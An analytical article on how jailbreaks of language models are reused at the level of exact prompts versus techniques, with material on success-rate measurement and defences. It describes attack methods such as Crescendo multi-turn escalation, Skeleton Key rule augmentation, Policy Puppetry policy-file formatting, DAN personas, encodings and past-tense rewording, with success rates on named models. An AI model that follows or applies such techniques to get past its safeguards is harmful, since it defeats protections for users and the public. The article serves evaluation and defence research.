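# Technique-level versus string-level reuse of language model jailbreaks

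## The difference between a jailbreak prompt and a jailbreak technique

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained or configured it to refuse. Attackers usually have only an ordinary user's access, so they cannot see the model's internal weights or hidden instructions and can control only the wording and arrangement of their requests. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, classifies jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection, the broader practice of steering a model with hostile text. Unlike other prompt injections, jailbreaks target the model's safety rules.

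People reuse a jailbreak by pasting the same prompt again or by writing a new prompt that uses the same technique. Blocking the prompt does not necessarily block the technique, so the claim that a jailbreak "no longer works" may be true only of the prompt. It is an empirical question whether techniques keep working after particular prompts are blocked, and whether this happens because fixes address only the superficial features of an attack. Answering it requires some agreement on what counts as a prompt, a technique and a working jailbreak.

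### How models refuse

Refusal comes first from training. Developers use reinforcement learning to make an already fluent model decline harmful requests, including those presented as fiction or as a hypothetical, according to *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), from the AI security company HiddenLayer.

Some developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block an exchange when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous exchanges and sometimes block harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This margin is much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and it leads to over-refusal, meaning refusals of reasonable requests.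 A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifier without producing anything dangerous, for example when the blocked request was a harmless coding task.

### What counts as success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model with a scoring guide. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an "attempt" in this definition is normally a forbidden request and not a single try at it. A tester who allows many tries per request and counts the best one will therefore report a much higher rate than a tester who allows one. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

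1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each try has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p*), 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success, and 392 tries give 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which a published method that sampled 392 answers per request scored 89% and a rival allowed only one answer scored 31%. The researchers concluded that their method was more effective, but Chouldechova and colleagues think the two scores measure different things.

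Plain repetition can do much of a jailbreak's work. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, fifty times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests got through at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier study that supplied the requests had reached 88% on the same model, under a slightly different judge. (Many of those requests were also not very harmful. Some asked for things no provider's policy forbids.)

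The choice of judge can matter even more than the number of tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated each request into a language that is rare in training data. It scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that the answer contained no refusal phrase, and 2.7% when a language model graded the answer for substance. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. A third judge, a trained classifier, also disagreed with the language model, scoring a nested-fiction attack at 0% where the language model scored it at 37.3%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated judges from the research literature and finds that they define success differently, which makes rates from separate studies hard to compare.

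Even using the same judge throughout can produce misleading comparisons. If α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems' answers. When a jailbreak appears to weaken from one model to the next, the judge's errors may therefore explain the drop.

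*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sends each system a plain harmful request (the seed prompt) as a baseline, then the same request reworked as a jailbreak (the attack prompt). Across eight open-weight systems, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The benchmark's judge is fallible and tends to mark safe answers as unsafe, so those three results could be noise, or the systems may have failed to interpret the reworked requests. The paper also raises the possibility that such systems react to the look of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it asks for. A system like that would do very well against familiar jailbreak texts, but its score would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

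### From a single text to a tactic

*Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025), from HiddenLayer, provides the most convenient vocabulary for the levels of reuse. It adapts the scheme of tactics, techniques and procedures, which began in military doctrine and later spread through cybersecurity, by replacing procedures with prompts. A prompt is the actual string or sequence of inputs that someone sends. A technique is a strategy that recurs across many prompts. A tactic groups techniques that exploit a model in a similar way. For example, faking a tool's output and faking an earlier conversation are separate techniques within the tactic of context manipulation. The attacker's objective is not one of the levels, because an analyst can see a prompt but has to guess at the motive.

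Parker and colleagues argue for working with techniques largely because, they say, prompts depend so much on context that they are "difficult to reuse or correlate across systems". They offer this as practitioners' experience, without measurements. The claim is in tension with their own company's announcement two months earlier, in which McCauley and colleagues reported that a single prompt worked unchanged on almost every major model. The two claims can both be true if prompts are usually hard to reuse, with a few exceptions.

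The taxonomy has no separate level for templates, which are fixed attack texts with a slot for the request. It should have one, because people often reuse templates.

| Level | What stays the same | What changes between uses |
|---|---|---|
| Literal prompt | Every character | Nothing |
| Template | The text around the slot | The request in the slot |
| Technique | The idea | The wording |
| Tactic | The kind of weakness exploited | The idea and the wording |

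The notation of Chouldechova and colleagues makes the same distinctions more exactly. A transformation τ turns a plain harmful request *P* into an attack prompt τ(*P*), and a jailbreaking method is a process that produces a set of such transformations. A literal prompt is one particular τ(*P*), and a template is one τ that an attacker applies to many requests. A technique is closest to a method, since it keeps yielding new transformations after a developer blocks the old ones.

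HiddenLayer has since revised the scheme. *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy* (Lu, 2026) kept the hierarchy but rebuilt the objectives around the standard security trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The objectives had previously been a flat list that mixed motives with methods. Lu also added three techniques, including one for invented justifications that make a forbidden request look legitimate. Several others were removed, one of them because it was too broad to distinguish from ordinary prompting, and a few became subtypes of other techniques. HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* now describes techniques as "repeatable patterns" abstracted from prompts.

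### Universal and transferable

Writers often confuse two other terms for how widely an attack works, "universal" and "transferable". A universal attack works for almost any forbidden request on a given model, while a transferable attack works on models other than the one it was made for. In McCauley and colleagues' nearly identical definitions, a universal attack elicits any kind of harmful content from a particular model, and a transferable attack elicits particular harmful content from any model. An attack can have either property without the other, as in this invented example, where a tester tries ten forbidden requests on three models and the attacker built every attack on model X.

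| Invented attack | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Universal on X? | Transferable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Yes | No |
| B | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 (same request) | 1 of 10 (same request) | No | Yes |
| C | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes |

Attack A gets one model to comply with any harmful request. Attack B works on every model but only for one particular request, so it may be trivial or very serious depending on what that request is.

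Universality is a matter of degree, and writers differ on its scope. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reserves the term for a method that broadly bypasses the safeguards and unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, scores breadth by how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on. A jailbreak could rate highly on that scale but be useless for producing hate speech, so it would not be universal as McCauley and colleagues use the word. News coverage can blur the difference between working across tasks and working across models. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* introduces a "universal" technique that breaks the guardrails of all major models, and a reader could easily take "universal" to mean only that it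 works on all those models.

A claim that a jailbreak transfers needs to specify whether the literal prompt or the technique transfers. A literal prompt transfers if the same characters work on another model. The claim that a technique transfers is weaker, because the attacker can rewrite the text for each new model.

### Three cases on the scale

"Do Anything Now", or DAN, was originally a specific text that early ChatGPT users copied from one another. It told the chatbot to play a character without restrictions. The name soon covered more than one string. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) lists eight named variants from another group's work and puts them under a single heading of its own. Whether a developer who blocked one variant had blocked "DAN" therefore depended on what the person using the name meant by it.

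Multi-turn escalation, in which the attacker approaches a forbidden request gradually over several messages, is almost necessarily a technique rather than a prompt. The attacker writes each message in response to the model's last reply, so there is no complete text to copy, although someone could replay the attacker's messages from an old conversation and hope that the new model answers similarly. HiddenLayer lists this technique as Crescendo. The February paper by Maple and colleagues leaves multi-turn attacks out of its classification because they depend on the state of the conversation and on an attacker who adapts, which makes individual instances hard to label.

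Policy-file formatting is harder to classify as a prompt or a technique. The attacker writes the prompt to resemble a policy or configuration file, which the model then treats as rules it has to follow. HiddenLayer published it in April 2025 under the name Policy Puppetry, and McCauley and colleagues call it both a "technique" and a "prompt template". They claim that a single unchanged prompt works on almost all the models they tried, that a template works on all of them (with small adjustments to the request for some reasoning models), and that the underlying idea still works when they shorten the text or change its format. Each claim could fail separately. For example, a later model might refuse the published text but accept a new file in another format, in which case there would be some evidence both for reports that the attack has stopped working and for reports that it still works.

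### When a new attack is the same technique

Claims about how long a jailbreak technique lasts depend on how broadly the technique is described, so whoever chooses the description can determine the answer. Suppose that a new model refuses every published persona text but answers a request framed as a scene from a play. If the technique is "role play", it still works, and it is hard to imagine a result that would ever show otherwise, since some fictional frame will probably get something past some model. If the technique is "the persona text with these rules in this order", it no longer works, but that description is so narrow that it identifies only a string.

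Broad descriptions of jailbreak techniques are common in the literature. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the attacks from a red-teaming contest (an organised attempt to break a model) into seven families. One family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appears in 696 dialogues, or 51.0% of the total. Because this family is so broad, people will keep using attacks that fall within it.

Broad categories can also be harder to apply consistently. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six language models labelled prompts by the kind of cyberattack requested. The study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Narrow categories such as keylogging and password cracking scored 0.60 or more, while "malware" scored 0.37. The study attributes the low agreement to overlapping meanings. These categories describe harms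 rather than jailbreak techniques, so the numbers do not carry over directly, but overlapping meanings would affect a label like "role play" at least as badly.

HiddenLayer guards against the opposite error, counting each rewording as a new technique. Its page for outside contributors asks for "a distinct attacker approach, not just a minor wording variation". The page does not specify where a variation stops being minor, and Parker and colleagues openly accept overlapping categories and borderline cases. Such loose boundaries are reasonable for a working vocabulary but less suitable for tracking a technique over several years, because an editor who merges two entries can change which techniques appear to have survived without anyone running a test.

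The February paper by Maple and colleagues is stricter because its purpose is measurement. Explicit decision rules must place every prompt in exactly one category, and independent annotators must reach the same answer. Categories must also keep their meaning over time, so a new kind of attack gets a new category and the existing ones stay the same. Maple and colleagues argue that otherwise an apparent trend mixes real improvement in the models with changes in the labels.

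Researchers can test a description of a technique by settling it before the experiment, then having people who did not write the new attacks sort them under it, ideally without knowing which ones succeeded. If the sorters disagree, the description is too vague to support any claim that the technique survived. If they accept only the original text, it describes a string. People can agree closely when the criterion is definite. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators judged whether each of 100 responses completely answered the original harmful question, and they reached a kappa of 0.86. Sorting attacks by technique is probably harder than making that yes-or-no judgement about success.

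The rule is hardest to apply to combined attacks. Maple and colleagues set aside prompts in which no single mechanism dominates, whereas Parker and colleagues expect prompts to mix techniques. HiddenLayer's bypass combined policy-file formatting with role play and, for some requests, a simple encoding. If a later version dropped the file format but kept the role play, sorters could all agree that it no longer used policy-file formatting, while its author still considered it the same attack. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which component the technique's name refers to.

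## Why a technique might outlast the prompts that use it

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) write in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as companies update their models and filters, while the underlying weakness persists. They say this in passing and do not measure it. If they are right, the weakness could persist for several reasons, each calling for a different response from developers.

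### Four explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that developers apply surface fixes, which block particular wordings or formats but miss reworded versions. A developer who sees a persona prompt spreading online might train the next model to refuse that text and a few hundred variants, without making it better at handling personas in general. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a "failure of invariance", meaning that the model's answer changes with the form of the request even though the harmful intent stays the same. A surface fix corrects the answer for only some of those forms.

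A technique may also last because it relies on abilities that a model needs to be useful, such as following instructions, keeping up a conversation and reading structured text. Attackers exploit these abilities through multi-turn escalation and policy-file formatting. To stop such a technique, developers would need a class-level fix, one that covers new wordings as well as old ones, and that fix would make the model worse at ordinary work.

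A technique could also outlast its prompts because attackers are persistent. People rewrite a failed prompt and try again, so a technique may survive only in the sense that someone who tries hard enough eventually finds a version that works.

Techniques may only seem to last because of how people name and remember attacks. A name as broad as "role play" will always fit some attack that works. People may also forget the techniques that stopped working. For example, if researchers knew a hundred techniques in 2023 and five still work, a reviewer who starts from the techniques people discuss today will find most of those five and few of the other ninety-five, and will conclude that techniques last.

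| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface fixes | Light rewording restores success within a try or two | Reworded prompts fail about as often as the original |
| Needed abilities | A class-level fix raises over-refusal, especially for harmless requests that use the same ability | A class-level fix has no lasting cost for harmless requests |
| Attackers' effort | Success keeps rising with the number of attempts and the attacker's skill | Success stays flat however many attempts the attacker makes |
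| Naming and memory | Survival looks much rarer when testers settle the list of techniques and their descriptions in advance | Most techniques on an old and complete list still work |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same technique. For instance, a surface fix leaves more working versions for a persistent attacker to find.

### Two failure modes of safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways safety training fails, and later papers still build on their account. One, which they call competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. Wei and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training objective penalised it for drifting too far from the original text predictor, even during safety training.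 An attacker can exploit the conflict by adding instructions that are harmless in themselves but hard to follow while refusing.

The other failure mode, mismatched generalisation, occurs because pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

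Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming and labelling the answers by hand. One attack, which told the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase, worked on 22% of the requests for GPT-4, compared with 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting and 3% when the requests were sent alone. Another attack listed rules against the usual language of refusals and worked on 25%, but on none when the rules were reversed. These controls show that the content of the added instructions mattered, since extra text alone did not have the same effect.

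An encoding attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of requests to the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The smaller model mostly failed to understand the requests. It did not refuse more often than GPT-4, and 91% of its answers were neither refusals nor on topic. Some techniques therefore start to work only when models become capable enough, which none of the four explanations predicts.

Competing objectives mainly support the explanation that techniques last because they exploit abilities the model needs, since a developer cannot remove instruction-following from a model that people use for that purpose. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve the problem either. As evidence, they note that the same attack principles worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, although specific prompts had to be modified. This is an early version of the claim that techniques outlast prompts, but they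 state it in half a sentence and give no figures.

Mismatched generalisation fits the surface-fix explanation better. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests in one encoding, an attacker can switch to another that the training did not cover. Developers can close such a gap without turning away many legitimate users, because few people have a good reason to send a chatbot encoded questions, but there are many gaps to close.

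It is not always clear which failure mode is responsible. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes the success of multi-turn attacks to both: models follow instructions from one turn to the next, and safety training has included few long conversations. If the shortage of long conversations is the main cause, developers can fix it by adding more, but if the main cause is instruction-following itself, adding more will help only by making the model somewhat less useful to ordinary users.

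*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026), a study from the company Aladdin Security, provides recent evidence for mismatched generalisation. The researchers tested combinations of familiar techniques on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm. One technique alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and three together succeeded 71.4% of the time. Shida and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to handle each technique separately but not in combination.

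I would be cautious about that result.

The two rates correspond to one category in seven and five in seven, so the effective sample is very small. The study reports results for only one of the three techniques on its own, and a pair of them did as well as all three. Shida and colleagues suggest another mechanism, that doing several demanding tasks at once leaves the model less capacity to reason about safety. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two mechanisms.

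The account as a whole remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues acknowledged they could confirm it only indirectly, because the companies do not publish how they train their models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

### What a broad fix costs

Wei and colleagues also found what looks like an early class-level fix. They tried four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. On GPT-4, three of the four worked on at least half of the requests. On Claude v1.3, three worked on 0% and the fourth, which added another trick, worked on 9%. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. This seems to have stopped most role-play attacks, but Claude also refused a harmless question about a mythical creature when it came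 inside one of these prompts. Other techniques still worked, and at least one attack succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, measured a similar trade-off for a simpler technique, asking about a harmful act in the past tense. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse such questions cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 0%, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. Training on fewer refusals left the attack's success rate at 24% and over-refusal at 6%. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic, so the increase probably reflects a general shift towards refusing and is weak evidence about how the model treats harmless questions in the past tense.

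Over-refusal can arise even when a technique does not depend on any needed ability. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace it to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. A request for help in making a fraudulent video contains a polite opening and a mention of making a video, and the model may learn to associate those with refusal too. The training they studied minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

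α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests)

A higher α puts more weight on refusing. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful content from the training requests and gave the harmless remainders to an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which seldom refuses even harmful requests. The model refused 3.6% of the remainders before this training, 71.4% after training with α at 0.2, and all of them with α at 1.

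The choice of harmless examples made a large difference. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the trained model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems. With only 248 examples that closely matched the harmless parts of the harmful requests, it refused 0.99%. The matched examples weakened the defence slightly: on one set of harmful requests, the share that got through rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. (Xue and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, so these figures say nothing about the quality of the answers.)

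A rise in over-refusal after a fix is weak evidence that the technique relies on an ability models need, because careless training could also cause it. The evidence would be stronger if the extra refusals fell mainly on harmless uses of that ability and persisted after the developer added well-matched harmless examples to the training data.

### The Pyramid of Pain

Computer security has an older argument for stopping techniques instead of individual attacks. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), David Bianco ranked the clues that defenders use to detect intruders by how much trouble losing each one causes an attacker. File hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, are at the bottom. Changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different hash. The next levels, in ascending order, are network addresses, domain names, the traces that an attacker's software leaves behind,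 and the software itself. The attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top.

An attacker can change a hash or a network address with almost no effort. A defender who detects the attacker's behaviour forces them to learn a new way of working, which takes far longer, and Bianco thought that some attackers would give up. He complained that defenders had just received a detailed public report on one hacking group and were mostly using its list of domain names, with little discussion of how the group's tools behaved. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, restate the principle in terms of resources, saying that an attacker needs more of them the higher on the pyramid a defender can detect the attack.

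A literal jailbreak prompt corresponds roughly to a file with a known hash, at the bottom of the pyramid, and a jailbreak technique to the behaviour at the top. By this analogy, techniques should outlast the published prompts that developers block.

Unlike a hash, which matches one exact file, a trained model generalises to some degree from its training examples, so the comparison fails in this respect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages, though in their own results it carried over poorly to the past tense. Training a model to refuse one prompt may therefore stop many rewordings of it, but finding out how many requires an experiment. Generalisation can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as it did with the mathematics problems, whereas a file hash almost never matches a harmless file.

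Some malware detection also allows for variation. Bianco mentions fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when a file changes slightly, and signatures that match variants of the same program. He ranks both near the level of tools, well above ordinary hashes. A trained refusal is probably closer to these than to an exact hash, although nobody can tell by inspecting the model which variants it covers.

Bianco's argument depends on new behaviour being hard for attackers to learn. But a jailbreaker can often read about a new technique online or combine two old ones, and Wei and colleagues warn that the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Stopping one technique may therefore set a jailbreaker back less than it would a hacking group.

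### How many wordings get through

Simple arithmetic shows how an imperfect fix and a persistent attacker interact. Suppose that a fix blocks each new wording of a technique with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* wordings survives is

1 − *p*^*N*

If *p*, the share of wordings a fix blocks, is 0.9, an attacker with 20 wordings has an 88% chance that at least one works. If *p* is 0.99, the chance falls to 18%. The better fix lets through a tenth as many wordings, but an attacker can offset this by trying about ten times as many, since 210 wordings bring the chance back to 88%. Writing them takes little effort because it can be automated, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, hundreds of failed attempts might attract the provider's attention.

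The assumption that the wordings succeed or fail independently is doubtful. They all share an idea, so a fix that catches nineteen of them will probably catch the twentieth. In the extreme case, a class-level fix covers either the whole technique or none of it. If it has a 90% chance of covering the technique, the attacker's chance of success is 10% whether they try one wording or a thousand.

Real fixes probably lie in between. Suppose a fix has an 80% chance of covering the whole technique and otherwise blocks each wording independently with probability 0.5. It also blocks any single wording with probability 0.9 (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). The table shows the chance that at least one wording still works after each kind of fix.

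| Fix | 1 wording | 5 wordings | 20 wordings | 100 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks each wording independently, *p* = 0.9 | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| Blocks each wording independently, *p* = 0.99 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 80% chance of covering the technique, otherwise blocks half | 10% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% chance of covering the technique, otherwise blocks nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

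Three of the four fixes let through 10% of wordings on average, so they look identical to a tester who tries one wording, and they have the same average success rate over any number of wordings. They differ only in how the successes cluster, so a study has to try many wordings of each technique and report how often all of them failed. A test with a single wording can even favour the wrong fix. In such a test, the independent fix with *p* = 0.99 looks ten times better than the all-or-nothing fix in the last row, but it does worse against anyone who tries eleven or more wordings.

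Harmful requests also differ in how easily a model gives way. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated jailbreak attempts on several leading models with 159 harmful requests. For each single request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. The average over all requests improved much more slowly. On most of the models it followed a power law,

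−log(average success rate after *k* attempts) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the type of attack. The cause is a small group of requests that almost never succeed on a single attempt. After many attempts the easy requests have all succeeded, and only the stubborn ones are left to improve the average. Llama 3 8B was an exception: every request eventually succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, and its average rose faster than a power law.

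The past-tense attack shows the same effect. It succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o on the first try and on 88% within twenty attempts. (The match with the 88% calculated above is a coincidence.) If every request had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, four attempts would have reached 97%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the attack weaker for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain words that alone prompt a refusal.

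A success rate that levels off after many attempts could mean that a fix for the whole class of attacks is working, or that some requests were always harder to jailbreak. Testers can tell which by running the same requests on the model from before the fix.

### Prompts can fade without a fix

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a prompt can stop working even when nobody has fixed anything, although the discussion so far has assumed a fix. Chang and colleagues took small models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different collections of text, with three runs per collection that differed only in their random seed, which set the model's starting values and the order of the text. They then gave every model the same safety training twice, varying only the order of the examples, and tested the resulting 150 models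 on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same text, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the text also differed. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a given model was still the best in 67% of comparisons after the safety training was repeated, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run, even though nobody had patched anything.

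A developer who releases a newly pretrained model may therefore break some well-known prompts by accident. If an attacker then rewords one of them and it works again, it will look as if a surface fix had failed. But the effect is limited, since the most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another training run on the same text. The models also had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems. Chang and colleagues counted any coherent answer other than a refusal as a success.

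Similarity between models may explain why other attacks keep working. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer when it was strong on the original model and when the original and target models had similar internal representations of text. They also increased transfer by training the original model only on the target's answers to harmless requests. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit something more basic than gaps in safety training. If successive models from one company have similar representations, an attack could keep working on new models regardless of what the developer did about particular wordings.

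The results of Chang and colleagues also add to the problem of selective memory. A prompt usually becomes famous because it worked unusually well on a particular model, so it is likely to do worse on the next one even if developers do nothing to block it. A technique is called long-lived because it has already lasted. Comparing famous prompts with long-lived techniques would therefore exaggerate the difference between them. For a fair comparison, researchers have to choose both before anyone knows how they will do on later models.

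## What security companies disclosed in 2024 and 2025

Security companies, and security teams at larger firms, made public many of the best-known jailbreak techniques of 2024 and 2025. They announce attacks that work and test them on the models available at the time, so their announcements are poor evidence about which attacks failed or how long the successful ones lasted. Some announcements give success rates from thousands of test cases, while others only list models with "yes" beside each one.

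### Crescendo

In April 2024, Microsoft announced Crescendo, a form of multi-turn escalation that opens with a harmless question on a related subject and builds each later step on the model's previous answer. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) first tried it by hand on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with ten forbidden tasks for each. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, with at most four attempts at each task.

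They counted attempts generously. When a model refused a question, they usually edited and resent it as part of the same attempt, if the chat service allowed this. Two of the 69 successes were answers from Google's chatbot that triggered an output filter, so an ordinary user presumably would not have seen them.

Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack with a program. GPT-4 writes each message in response to the target's last reply, and the program withdraws and rewords any message that the target refuses. The program made ten independent attempts at each of 50 tasks from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. GPT-4 also judged the answers. A further GPT-4 check reviewed the judge's reasoning, because the judge sometimes found that an answer completed the task but did not mark it as a success because the answer broke safety rules.

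| Attack | GPT-4, average over runs | GPT-4, tasks with at least one success | Gemini Pro, average over runs | Gemini Pro, tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Highest of four earlier attacks | 40.0% | 86% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Lowest of four earlier attacks | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

Crescendo's average was therefore 16 to 34 percentage points higher than the earlier attacks' on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 points higher on Gemini Pro. The paper's abstract gives the margins as 29–61% and 49–71%, but these are the gaps divided by Crescendo's own success rate, not percentage points. "Higher" normally means relative to the earlier attacks' rates, which would give about 40% to 155% on GPT-4, so the abstract's figures understate the improvement.

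Crescendo's advantage is much smaller for an attacker who can keep trying. When measured by the share of tasks with at least one success, it leads the best earlier attack by 12 points on GPT-4 and 8 on Gemini Pro. The comparison may also slightly overstate Crescendo's lead. The next-best attack on GPT-4 by this measure was many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying. Its inventors had released no code, so Russinovich and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, with fewer and different examples.

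On 100 tasks from another benchmark, HarmBench, Crescendo had an average success rate of 63.2%, against 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. The program never succeeded on nine of those tasks, but the researchers completed all nine by hand. Some of Crescendo's failures were therefore due to the program, and a weak automated attacker can make a technique look less effective than it is.

One experiment in the paper tests whether attackers can reuse the text of a multi-turn attack. The researchers took the attacker's messages from conversations with other models and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, even when a message referred to something the original model had written. The reused messages worked for most of the 15 tasks, although messages written for the target model worked better. The success rate was at least 90% on both models for a piece of election misinformation, but close to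 zero for some tasks, including a racist manifesto. So even when a technique depends on adapting to the model, some of its text can be reused, at least for requests that models refuse only weakly.

Exact wording can still matter. In a three-message sequence aimed at getting Llama 2 70B to swear, the estimated chance of compliance was 99.9%, but it fell below 1% when the last message named the forbidden word instead of referring back to the model's own answer. Both figures are estimates based on how the model was likely to begin its reply. Rewording can break a working attack as well as revive a blocked one, so a technique may seem to have stopped working when the tester has only worded it badly.

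Russinovich and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft about Crescendo three months before publishing. None asked for a delay, and one worked with the researchers to improve its filters. Microsoft updated the software behind its Copilot assistants and adapted its input filters to read the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. It reported that reading the whole conversation "significantly reduced" Crescendo's effectiveness even without improvements to the detectors, but it gave no figures. This filter is an attempt at a class-level fix, since it looks for the pattern of escalation rather than particular words.

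The paper by Russinovich and colleagues appeared at USENIX Security in August 2025. A few weeks earlier, Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, wrote that they knew of no defences against multi-turn jailbreaks except output filters. Microsoft's own input filter seems to contradict this, unless they meant only defences that researchers had published and tested. The problem persists in later models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, found that frontier models rank differently under multi-turn attacks than under single-turn ones.

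### Skeleton Key

Microsoft disclosed a second technique in June 2024 in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*. The user asks the model to add to its behaviour rules instead of abandoning them. The added rule tells the model to answer every request and put a warning before harmful material. If the model agrees, the user can then ask for forbidden content directly, whereas Crescendo requires an indirect approach.

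In tests in April and May 2024, Microsoft found that the technique worked on seven models: Llama 3 70B, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Command R Plus. Microsoft said all seven complied fully with requests in areas including explosives, bioweapons and self-harm. It did not report how many requests it sent, how often it tried each one or who judged the answers. It named only the models on which the technique worked and one partial exception, so the total number tested is unknown.

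GPT-4 was the exception. The request failed in an ordinary user message but worked in the system message, which holds the standing instructions a developer normally writes for an application. Most applications do not let users write there, but anyone who reaches the model directly through its programming interface can. Microsoft concluded that separating the two kinds of message made GPT-4's behaviour harder for attackers to override.

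However, OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and older GPT-3.5 Turbo both complied, so resistance did not simply increase with each release. GPT-4 was also vulnerable to another technique, Crescendo, which succeeded against it at least once on 49 of 50 tasks. Because a model can resist one technique but not another, a "no" in a table may show little beyond how that model responded to that technique.

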